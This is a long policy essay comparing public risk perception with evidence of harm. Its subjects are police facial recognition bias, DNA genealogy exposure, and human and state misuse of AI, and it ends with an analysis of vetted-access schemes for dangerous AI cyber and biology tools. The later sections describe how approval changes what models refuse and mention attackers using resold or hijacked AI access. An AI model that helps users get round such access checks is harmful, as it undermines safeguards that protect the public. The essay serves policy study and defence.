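Surveys and opt-out counts measure what people will accept from each user of a technology, not how much harm each user does. Someone who trusts the police with a camera but distrusts a shop may be right about which is more dangerous, may be mistaken, or may be objecting to something other than danger. Telling these apart requires evidence about harm that does not come from asking the public. That evidence is now quite good for police facial recognition, but recent and patchy for the misuse of AI.

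### Dread, novelty and control

Psychologists began comparing public opinion with death statistics in the 1970s. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked several groups to rate the risk of dying from 30 activities and technologies. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, both put nuclear power first, while risk experts put motor vehicles first and nuclear power 20th. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the hazards. The experts' ratings followed those estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths, while the public's ratings followed the estimates only moderately.

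Ignorance of the death toll does not explain this. Lay respondents gave nuclear power one of the lowest estimates of any hazard for deaths in an average year, but they thought a disastrous year could kill a great many.

Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes later work in which people rated 81 hazards on 18 characteristics. Factor analysis, a method for finding which ratings rise and fall together, reduced most of the characteristics to two factors. One was dread, which combined horror with lack of control, potential for catastrophe and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. The other was unfamiliarity, which covered hazards that are new, invisible, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it, regardless of how many deaths it was expected to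 cause.

An AI model that helps someone make a pathogen would presumably score high on both. A wrong name on a list of possible suspects would score low on dread, because it is an undramatic mistake that affects one person at a time.

The two factors predict less than Slovic's charts suggest. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that the strong correlations come from averaging everyone's ratings for each hazard, which removes the differences between people. When he analysed individual ratings, the same characteristics explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in perceived risk.

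The public may also judge a hazard differently when someone is responsible for it. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom describes a 1987 study by the US Environmental Protection Agency in which experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of 31 environmental problems. In polls from around the same time, the public ranked chemical waste and water pollution highest and indoor air pollution much lower. Chemical waste usually has an owner to blame, while radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground.

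Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, tried to explain why risks that experts consider minor sometimes cause great public concern. They argued that psychology, institutions and culture interact with a hazard and can magnify or shrink the public's response to it. Stories about officers who misused number-plate cameras probably magnified Americans' concern in this way.

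### Errors or values

Slovic thought that the public's idea of risk included legitimate concerns that expert assessments leave out. Suppose that mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill 100 people a year. The mountaineers chose the risk and enjoy the climbing, whereas the plant's neighbours did not choose it and get none of the profits. A person can call the plant worse without getting the numbers wrong, because they are also weighing fairness and consent, which a death rate omits.

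The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepted that some public judgements work like this but thought Slovic was too generous about the rest. In *Risk and Reason* (2002), he argued that people often focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is, and that they overlook the new risks created by avoiding one. Rules based on such fears can divert money from uses that would save more lives.

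*The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment that supports Sunstein on one point. People who read that a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although they had read nothing about the risks. A beneficial technology may well be risky, so these respondents were judging risk by their general feeling about the technology. If the same happens with actors, people who like an organisation will underestimate the harm it could do. Siegrist's finding that trust is associated with lower perceived risk is consistent with this.

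One way to tell whether people's judgements rest on factual errors or on values is to give them the facts and ask again. If they change their minds, the first answer probably rested on a mistake. If they still object, the objection may rest on values. The nuclear results are partial evidence of the second case, since people who knew that few died each year still feared the technology. But they also expected a huge disaster, and that factual belief could have been wrong.

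Experts' judgements also reflect their own attitudes. In Pew's 2024 survey of 1,013 American AI experts, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Both groups know the technology, so a difference in knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap.

### False matches in police facial recognition

When the Home Office offered people a list of concerns about police facial recognition, only 19% ticked inaccuracy and 20% ticked bias. Essex Police, however, paused its live facial recognition after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator. Official test results published in December 2025 show how often the software used for retrospective searches makes errors, and for whom.

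The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use for retrospective searches of the Police National Database. The test compared photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, against about 180,000 custody images divided evenly between Asian, Black and white men and women.

In one set of 3,513 searches, the database held another picture of the person, and the software ranked the right person first in all but three. In the other set of 3,914 searches, the laboratory removed the person's picture, so any match would be false.

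Without a cutoff, a search for someone who is not in the database will still return up to 200 of the most similar faces, all of them wrong. The police therefore set a threshold, a minimum similarity score below which the software discards a face. Raising the threshold removes false matches, but it also discards some correct ones, usually when the picture is poor. The table shows the laboratory's results at five settings. The second column gives the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The columns after it give the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a false match.

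| Threshold | Right person found | False match, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black people returned a false match about 140 times as often as searches for white people (5.5% against 0.04%). That ratio is very uncertain because the white rate was so close to zero that one or two more errors would have changed it greatly. The gap of about 5 percentage points is more reliable. As the threshold falls, the ratio shrinks but the gap grows, reaching 39 points at 0.70. The pattern also depends on more than race, since the rate for Black men at 0.80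 was only 0.4%.

The strictest setting, 0.90, has a different bias. Nobody was falsely matched, but the software found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. Police using that setting would more often fail to find Black people, whether they were suspects or missing persons.

A false match does more harm to the person in the database, who may get a visit from the police, than to the stranger in the picture. The laboratory calculated who would be falsely matched if the people searched for had the same ethnic and gender mix as those arrested by police. At a threshold of 0.70, Asian men would make up 27% of the top false matches, compared with about 7% of the arrests it used. Black women would make up 9%, compared with 1% of arrests, and white men 29%, compared with 69%.

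Even accurate software can burden some groups more than others if the police use it on them more often. Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026) notes that ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales officers selected for face checks by phone in 2025, but about 7% of the local population.

The police have not disclosed their threshold. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.80 or below reach that rate, and at those thresholds the differences between groups are large.

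Real searches should also produce more false matches than the test did, because the Police National Database holds about 19 million custody images, over 100 times as many as the test database. If every comparison had the same independent chance of error, a false match rate of 0.2% against 180,000 images would rise to about 19% against 19 million (1 − 0.998^106). This is a rough estimate, because the errors are not independent and some software adjusts its scores to the size of the database.

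Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold to reduce the bias, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

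Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 lost only 1.6% of correct matches in the laboratory test, but the test pictures were mostly sharp and well framed, and CCTV stills often are not. Some of the leads that the forces lost will have been correct and others will have pointed to innocent people. The drop from 56% to 14% does not show the proportion of each, which we would need to know to judge whether the police were right to reverse the change.

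The public could not have taken any of this into account, because the Home Office ran its survey four months after police chiefs heard about the bias and eleven months before the ministry published it. The regulator did not know either. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls it "disappointing" that the ICO had not been told, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. In this case people underestimated a risk partly because the actor they trusted had not made the evidence public.

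The Home Office's main answer is that trained staff check every match and must find other evidence before acting. His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary examined that safeguard in a report published in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of The Guardian's coverage, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match is only a lead, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on one. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software, cites the inspectors' figures of 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, 74% of which returned at least one possible match. The rate was 56% in 2024. A looser threshold, a larger database or better pictures could each explain the rise.

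As of November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, according to Wilding and Boffey, but nobody knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match. Inspectors also found that the police do not always log their searches, so some errors will never be discovered.

Better software should reduce the problem. The police were using a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, which the company has since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office's companion *Summary* (2025) reports that the replacement, made by Idemia, can search accurately at settings with no significant difference between groups.

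The error rate of live facial recognition depends heavily on the denominator. Police in Western Australia scanned 1,380,882 faces in a five-month trial, which led to 122 arrests and nine incorrect alerts. That is about one error for every 153,000 faces scanned, or one for every 14 arrests. The first figure matters to a passer-by wondering whether the camera will pick them out, and the second is closer to what an officer needs to know before stopping someone. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate.

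### Relatives who never took a DNA test

In the choice experiment on genetic genealogy, the privacy of a site's customers accounted for 1% of the swing in people's choices, but customers are only a small part of the population that such a site exposes.

The best-known estimate, from *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (2018) by Yaniv Erlich and colleagues, is that about 60% of searches for Americans of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents.

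The researchers worked with the DNA of 1.28 million people who had used a consumer testing service. They treated each person in turn as the unknown source of a crime-scene sample and looked for relatives among everyone else. They left out very close relatives, because families often buy tests together and this would have made matches look more common than they are for a stranger. They then counted how often the best remaining match shared more than 100 centimorgans of DNA, roughly what one would expect of a third cousin or closer. (A centimorgan is a unit of genetic distance, and a parent and child share about 3,400.)

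A simplified calculation shows why such a small database can include relatives of so many people. Suppose everyone has 200 relatives who are third cousins or closer, and a random 0.5% of the population has joined. The chance that none of a person's 200 relatives has joined is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so about 63% of people have at least one relative in the database. If 2% have joined, that chance falls to 0.98^200, or just under 2%. Erlich and colleagues based their own 2% estimate on a fuller model, which allows for family size and the chance that distant cousins share no detectable DNA.

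Finding a cousin does not identify the suspect. The researchers estimated that a typical match would leave about 850 relatives as candidates. Knowing where the person lived to within 100 miles would remove 57% of them, knowing their age to within five years would remove 91% of the rest, and knowing their sex would halve what remained. That would leave about 16 people (850 × 0.43 × 0.09 × 0.5), few enough for detectives to check. Missing records, adoptions and relatives who refuse to help can still cause a search to fail.

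The 60% applies to Americans of European descent because they are the most likely to have bought a test. People from groups with fewer customers are harder to find this way. The burden therefore falls on different people than it does with police facial recognition, whose errors mostly affect minorities.

This does not prove that respondents in the choice experiment misjudged the risk. They cared a lot about relatives' privacy when police might collect a relative's DNA secretly. But every programme they could choose searched a database that already exposed people who had not joined, so the experiment could not show whether anyone minded this exposure. Researchers could tell half of a survey's respondents that a cousin's DNA test may make them findable, then check whether that half supports police searches less than the other half does.

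### Who misuses AI

The American public is much more pessimistic about AI than the people who work on it. Stanford HAI reproduces Pew's 2024 comparison, in which 73% of experts but 23% of the public expected AI to improve how people do their jobs over the next 20 years. For medical care the figures were 84% and 44%, and for criminal justice 32% and 19%. The two groups nearly agreed about elections, where 11% of experts and 9% of the public expected AI to have a good effect.

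These questions are about AI's effects, not the people behind it. Experts and the public gave much closer answers when Pew asked about actors. In the same survey, 55% of experts and 59% of the public had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so distrust of the companies does not come only from lay misunderstanding.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Asked how much concern various scenarios deserve, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. The same share did so for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Given a choice of goals for AI policy, most American voters chose keeping AI from the country's enemies, but the pollster did not include preventing its abuse at home among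 the options.

In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents worried more about people using AI for harm than about autonomous agents. This fits the record so far, since most of the serious harm investigators documented in 2026 had a human attacker behind it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency thought the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

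Neither route fits neatly into the categories that surveys use. An attacker with an open model is not an AI company's customer, so trust in AI companies has little bearing on them. Resold access starts with an account that looked to the provider like an ordinary customer's.

States also misuse AI. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes Russian operators who ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. In late October hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigators found that the thieves had prepared for months and hijacked one of the company's own AI tools. Binance would probably have been rated among the safer users under a vetting scheme, because it is a large firm with a clear need for good security.

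This evidence covers some actors better than others, which affects their ranking. An AI company can see misuse on its own service, but no one receives records from an open model running on an attacker's computer. Governments publicise their rivals' operations but rarely their own. Misuse by employees with approved access may look like normal work. The published cases therefore show that criminals and hostile states misuse AI, but provide little evidence of how often trusted users do.

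### Trusted people with dangerous access

Biological weapons have a longer record, which includes people and governments that would have passed most tests of trustworthiness. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He had legitimate access to the spores and had helped the investigators analyse the attack.

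Ivins killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. A 2011 review by the US National Research Council found that the genetic evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist from the same laboratory, Steven Hatfill, and the government settled with him for $5.8 million. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists later judged that Ivins's history of mental illness should have kept him from getting clearance. The checks did not work, and investigators took years after the attack to tell one insider from another.

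States have gone much further. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. By contrast, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 and made nobody ill, because it used a harmless vaccine strain.

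These cases are too few to give a rate. Thousands of scientists have worked with dangerous pathogens without attacking anyone, and most governments have kept to the treaty. The cases do suggest that skill and access make an attack much more damaging, and that membership of a respected institution does not rule one out.

### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how a small trusted group can be more dangerous than a large open one. Suppose 1,000 vetted users have a powerful AI model, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. A million members of the public use a weaker model, and each has a 1 in a million chance of misusing it in a given year. Expected harm is the number of users, times each user's yearly chance of misuse, times the damage each act of misuse does.

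| | Vetted users | Open users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Yearly chance of misuse, each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected incidents a year | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one incident in a year | About 10% | About 63% |
| Expected damage if every incident does 1 unit | 0.1 | 1 |
| Expected damage if a vetted user's incident does 20 units | 2 | 1 |

If every incident is equally bad, open access is ten times as harmful as access limited to a vetted group. If a skilled insider with the stronger model does 20 times as much damage per incident, the vetted group is twice as harmful. The two are equally harmful when the insider does ten times as much damage.

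In this world, the public would draw the wrong lesson from experience. In nine years out of ten, nobody would hear of an incident among vetted users, while open users would cause one in most years. After a decade, there would still be a 37% chance that no vetted user had ever misused the model, and people would reasonably but wrongly take such a clean record as proof that vetting had made it safe.

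The ranking of the two groups also depends on the vetted users' yearly chance of misuse, which nobody could measure well. If that chance were 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, their expected damage would halve to 1 unit and match that of the open users. With 1,000 users, telling those two rates apart would take many decades of records.

### Which disagreements are about risk

A rough test for whether an objection is about risk is to ask whether it would remain if the actor never made mistakes, leaked anything or broke its own rules. If it would, the objection is about something else. Evidence about harm can show whether objections about risk are too strong or too weak.

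The public probably overestimates the threat that hackers pose to police facial recognition. The most common worry in the Home Office survey was misuse or hacking, but the failures that inspectors and journalists have since documented came from software errors and from staff who trusted the faulty results. This evidence is limited, because a successful hack might go unnoticed and the survey's wording combined hacking with misuse by the police. Fear of hacking is well founded for a DNA company, however, as the breach at 23andMe showed.

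People may also overestimate the risk that AI companies will carry out attacks themselves. Outsiders carried out the cyberattacks of 2026, though the companies built the tools and failed to keep some of them from attackers. But much of the distrust of company leaders is about their power and motives, and counting cyberattacks cannot show whether that distrust is justified.

People tend to underestimate the risk from actors they already trust, who can include a police officer who accepts a false match without questioning it or a scientist with a security clearance. If trust makes people perceive less risk, as Siegrist's model holds, then they will be slowest to notice harm from the actors they trust most. An organisation with a good reputation also has more to lose by publishing its errors, which may partly explain why the police algorithm's bias took over a year to become public.

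Some objections remain even when the risk of harm is low. Very few British adults would let supermarkets track shoppers with facial recognition, even assuming safeguards were in place. A perfectly accurate system would not satisfy someone who thinks a shop has no business identifying them, because it would identify them every time. Similarly, a better model would not satisfy someone who objects to AI surveillance of citizens, because it would make the surveillance more effective. Customers of a DNA site who object to a sale, or a cousin who objects to being findable at all, may accept that they are very unlikely to be harmed and still object that nobody asked for their consent.

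## What the evidence implies for tiered access to dangerous AI

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a scheme that lets approved users do security work that their ordinary safeguards would block. Biosecurity researchers have proposed something similar for AI tools in biology. The schemes differ in whom they admit, what they check and how someone can lose access, and surveys suggest that people care about at least some of these differences.

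### Anthropic and Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, which let an attacker crash any computer running the OpenBSD operating system by connecting to it, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source code.

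Anthropic added 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, some of them in the power, water and healthcare sectors. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access. In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme that anyone with a paid account can apply to. The table shows the scheme's three tiers, as Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes them.

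| Tier | Who can apply | Work allowed | Main checks | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Photo ID or business registration, a description of the work, secure sign-in | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, writing exploits | Also background checks on staff and proof of expertise, such as an accreditation or a redacted test report | Up to 75 |
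| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight software | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review with the US government | Up to 25 |

Every tier includes recent Mythos models. The tiers differ in how much security work the safeguards allow, but some acts, such as extortion and the mass destruction of data, are off limits to everyone. In six months, Anthropic expanded access from about 50 organisations it had picked to any individual who can prove their identity and describe suitable work.

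Anthropic retains users' data by default, and its staff review activity that automated systems flag. It may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days and keep the ordinary models in the meantime. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users can appeal the suspension of their whole account through a form, but Anthropic's own staff consider the appeal.

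Some applicants can be refused for reasons they cannot change. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* mentions the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access. It also says Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on or repurpose the capabilities.

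### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI aimed for wider access sooner. A week after the Mythos announcement, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was extending its scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to rely instead on clear criteria and increasingly automatic identity checks.

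OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how approving a user changes what a model will do. GPT-5.5 refuses to write a working exploit for a published flaw unless the user is approved, and even then it refuses to run the exploit against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to selected specialists, will run it. OpenAI trained this version to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more skilled.

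OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak and divides it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and is open to adults who pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks and is open only to organisations, with a few exceptions. OpenAI decides every application, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Users may not extend their access to outside customers.

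A refused applicant has little recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. People can also lose access for reasons unrelated to misuse, such as turning off a required security setting. OpenAI once removed some individual users because of its own technical error, apologised, and told them to reapply under the current rules with no guarantee of approval.

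### A proposal for biological tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a scheme for controlling access to AI tools that predict or design proteins, genomes and viruses. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that also works on biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The checks on users depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether they download the whole model or send requests to a copy that the developer hosts.

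| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the model | Who may use a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
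| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data on their variants | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

The developer or the platform that hosts the tool would decide who gets access. At level 2 it might check an applicant's email address and institution. At level 3 it might hold a video call and look for publications, and at level 4 it would also ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the project. Companies that make DNA to order already screen customers in similar ways.

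The host of a model can monitor requests for unusual numbers or patterns, and can refuse an output, question the user or end their access. None of this works once a user has downloaded the model, so the proposed licences for levels 3 and 4 forbid passing it on. The scheme was still a proposal in early 2026, when NTI was planning to define the risk levels more precisely and help build a demonstration platform.

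*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes a larger role for research institutions. A university would vouch for its scientists and accept responsibility for vetting them. The developer would screen the sequences the tool produces and watch for activity that does not match a scientist's stated research.

### The cryptography findings

Companies can also restrict access to what a model has discovered. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods.

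In July Anthropic had published another cryptographic attack in full, this one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, told HAWK's designers in June, and informed a public mailing list when it released the results. The difference in disclosure probably reflects how many systems each finding puts at risk. HAWK was only a proposal, whereas the weaknesses announced in December affect cryptography already in use, which many organisations will take years to replace. The two companies expect to finish switching to newer standards in the first half of 2027.

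Official statements made the danger hard to judge. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said on 2 December that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued another notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings unsettled markets.

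### From opinion to access rules

YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) found in April 2026 that 76% of American adult citizens said publicly available AI tools should not be allowed to provide instructions for making weapons, while 7% said they should. Each of the 1,082 respondents saw 10 of the 15 items, so about 720 answered this one. The result does not establish support for vetting, because the question was about chatbots that anyone can use and did not mention who was asking or what the weapon was. Someone who answered "no" might be happy for an army laboratory to have the same instructions, or might want no AI to give them to anybody.

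None of the polls and experiments discussed so far varied who was applying for a dangerous AI capability. RAND's question about who should run advanced AI came closest, but it did not mention vetting. Evidence about particular applicants therefore has to come mainly from research on cameras, DNA and health data.

Another item in YouGov's poll illustrates why the applicant could matter. Some 77% of respondents said that public AI tools should not be allowed to identify private individuals in images without their consent. Yet 64% of people in England and Wales supported police use of facial recognition, which often does the same thing. The countries and questions differ, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction fits the idea that people judge the user as well as the technology.

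The evidence on which actors to admit is fairly consistent, but almost all of it is by analogy with other technologies. For both facial recognition and genetics, people rank commercial users at or near the bottom and usually prefer doctors, universities or the police. An access scheme that simply followed this ranking would work badly for cybersecurity. It would exclude companies such as Apple and Microsoft, which can fix their own products, and so leave the public less safe.

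Evidence on public opinion also gives little support for the checks that companies emphasise most. Anthropic asks for certificates, accreditations and test reports. In the policing experiment by Schiff and colleagues, however, an agency's expertise and resources had no effect on people's views of its AI. That is one experiment on another kind of AI, but it suggests that checking competence wins little public approval. The checks are still worth making because they reduce risk.

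The evidence that purpose matters is stronger, and some of it concerns AI. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, the aim of AI rules affected people's choices about four times as much as who wrote the rules. This favours approving a particular project over approving an organisation for anything it might do. The level 4 rule for biological tools comes closest to project-by-project approval. Anthropic and OpenAI ask applicants what they will do and limit them to systems they have permission to test, but one approval then covers many tasks.

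A stated purpose is also easy to fake, so the provider has to check it against what the user later does. Any rule about purpose therefore includes data retention and human review of flagged activity. No survey seems to have described these measures to respondents, so we don't know whether the public would see them as part of the rule.

Polls show strong support for outside checks on AI companies. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 65% of voters preferred required government review of the most capable models, while 22% preferred voluntary review. Support for required review was weaker among voters aged 18 to 34, at 50%. These questions concern how companies release models, not how approved customers use them. The evidence on checks for users comes from analogous cases and is mixed. A warrant helped in the DNA experiment, but an ethics committee did not help in the data-sharing experiment.

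Both companies' schemes have weak outside checks. Each company writes the rules, monitors the users and hears the complaints, which is the sort of unchecked power that Pettit objected to. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best choice to run projects like Glasswing. Under its October rules, the US government is the only outsider involved in reviewing applicants, and only for the top tier.

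In polls about who should set safety standards, people preferred government to companies and independent experts to both. Those polls did not cover who should approve individual users. In the Pentagon dispute, more people sided with the company than with the Pentagon.

Requiring both a company and a public body to approve a user before granting the most dangerous capabilities would fit all these results, since either could refuse. Anthropic's top tier resembles this, although its description of a review "in collaboration with" the government leaves open whether the government can block an applicant. Nobody appears to have polled the public on a double veto, so public support for one is a guess.

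### Four applicants

The table applies this evidence to four imaginary applicants. The second column is an inference, mostly from surveys about other technologies.

| Applicant | Likely acceptance | Main risk | Safeguard that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| National cyber agency | Fairly high at home, low for a rival state | Keeps the flaws it finds for spying | A duty to report flaws, audited from outside |
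| Hospital's security contractor | Mixed, because the purpose is popular and the type of user is not | Criminals steal or buy its access | The hospital authorises each job and receives the logs |
| Independent researcher | Unknown, and probably lower than for an institution | Nobody can be sure of a stranger's intentions | A lower tier, someone to vouch for them, and a proper appeal |
| Police force seeking surveillance tools | High for serious crimes, low for mass tracking | Authorised use harms innocent people | A warrant, published error rates and logged searches |

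A national cyber agency would pass almost any identity check, and defending hospitals and power stations is a popular purpose. But many such agencies are close to intelligence services. The NSA both secures American systems and spies on foreign ones, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. An agency that finds a flaw in a popular phone can tell the manufacturer or keep quiet and use it. If a small vetted group can be more dangerous than a large open one because each misuse does far more damage, a state is the most likely example.

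The public, or at least the part of it that trusts the current government, probably accepts the agency's access more readily than the risk justifies. Identity checks would not help, since nobody doubts who the agency is. A better safeguard is to require the agency to report every flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time, and to have an outside auditor compare the provider's logs with the reports. If the agency refuses, the provider learns something about how it planned to use the model.

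The hospital's contractor is in nearly the opposite position. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter in which more than 100 companies warned that hospitals and other critical services had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. Few people would object to protecting a hospital, but the applicant is a private firm that most patients have never heard of. In the German cancer experiment, companies scored lowest even when every recipient promised to keep the data safe.

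The main technical risk with this applicant is that attackers will take over its account, since some attackers this autumn used resold access to commercial models. Short-lived credentials and hardware keys address that risk, but they would probably not reassure patients, who would want to know that the hospital is in charge. Anthropic's rules for contractors come close to providing that assurance. A security firm needs separate approval to work for clients, its own staff must operate the model, and the client receives only finished reports or repaired code. If the hospital also had to authorise each job and could inspect the logs, patients could judge the hospital, which they know, instead of an unfamiliar security firm. OpenAI does not let contractors use ordinary Daybreak access for client work, and directs such work to a partner programme.

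Independent researchers find many software flaws, and refusing them access harms everyone who uses the software. Pollsters have not asked the public about them. People like independent scientific bodies, but a researcher working alone has no institution behind them. Van den Bos and colleagues found that fair procedure matters most when an authority is unfamiliar. If the same is true of AI users, a clear and fair vetting process should increase public acceptance of an unknown researcher more than of a famous company.

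Both companies limit individuals to their lower tier, which seems proportionate because a wrong decision does the least harm there. The bigger problem is mistaken refusal. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher at a large company describes passing the identity check but still being turned down. Anthropic had approved the same person at once. OpenAI's support staff said they could not escalate the case or find out what was wrong. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but it matches OpenAI's own account of what its support staff can do.

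Tyler's work suggests giving rejected applicants a reason and a chance to reply to someone who can change the decision. A provider could tell a real applicant whether the problem was a document, an account or the work they described, while withholding details that would help an impostor. Software maintainers or operators of bug bounty schemes, which pay people for reporting flaws, could also vouch for researchers, much as universities would for biologists.

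A police force that wants AI for surveillance is the hardest of the four cases. The companies' cybersecurity schemes would not cover it because they are for defence, but another provider might consider the request. The surveys on facial recognition showed that public support for the same force using the same tool can be very high when it looks for criminals and very low when it tracks citizens.

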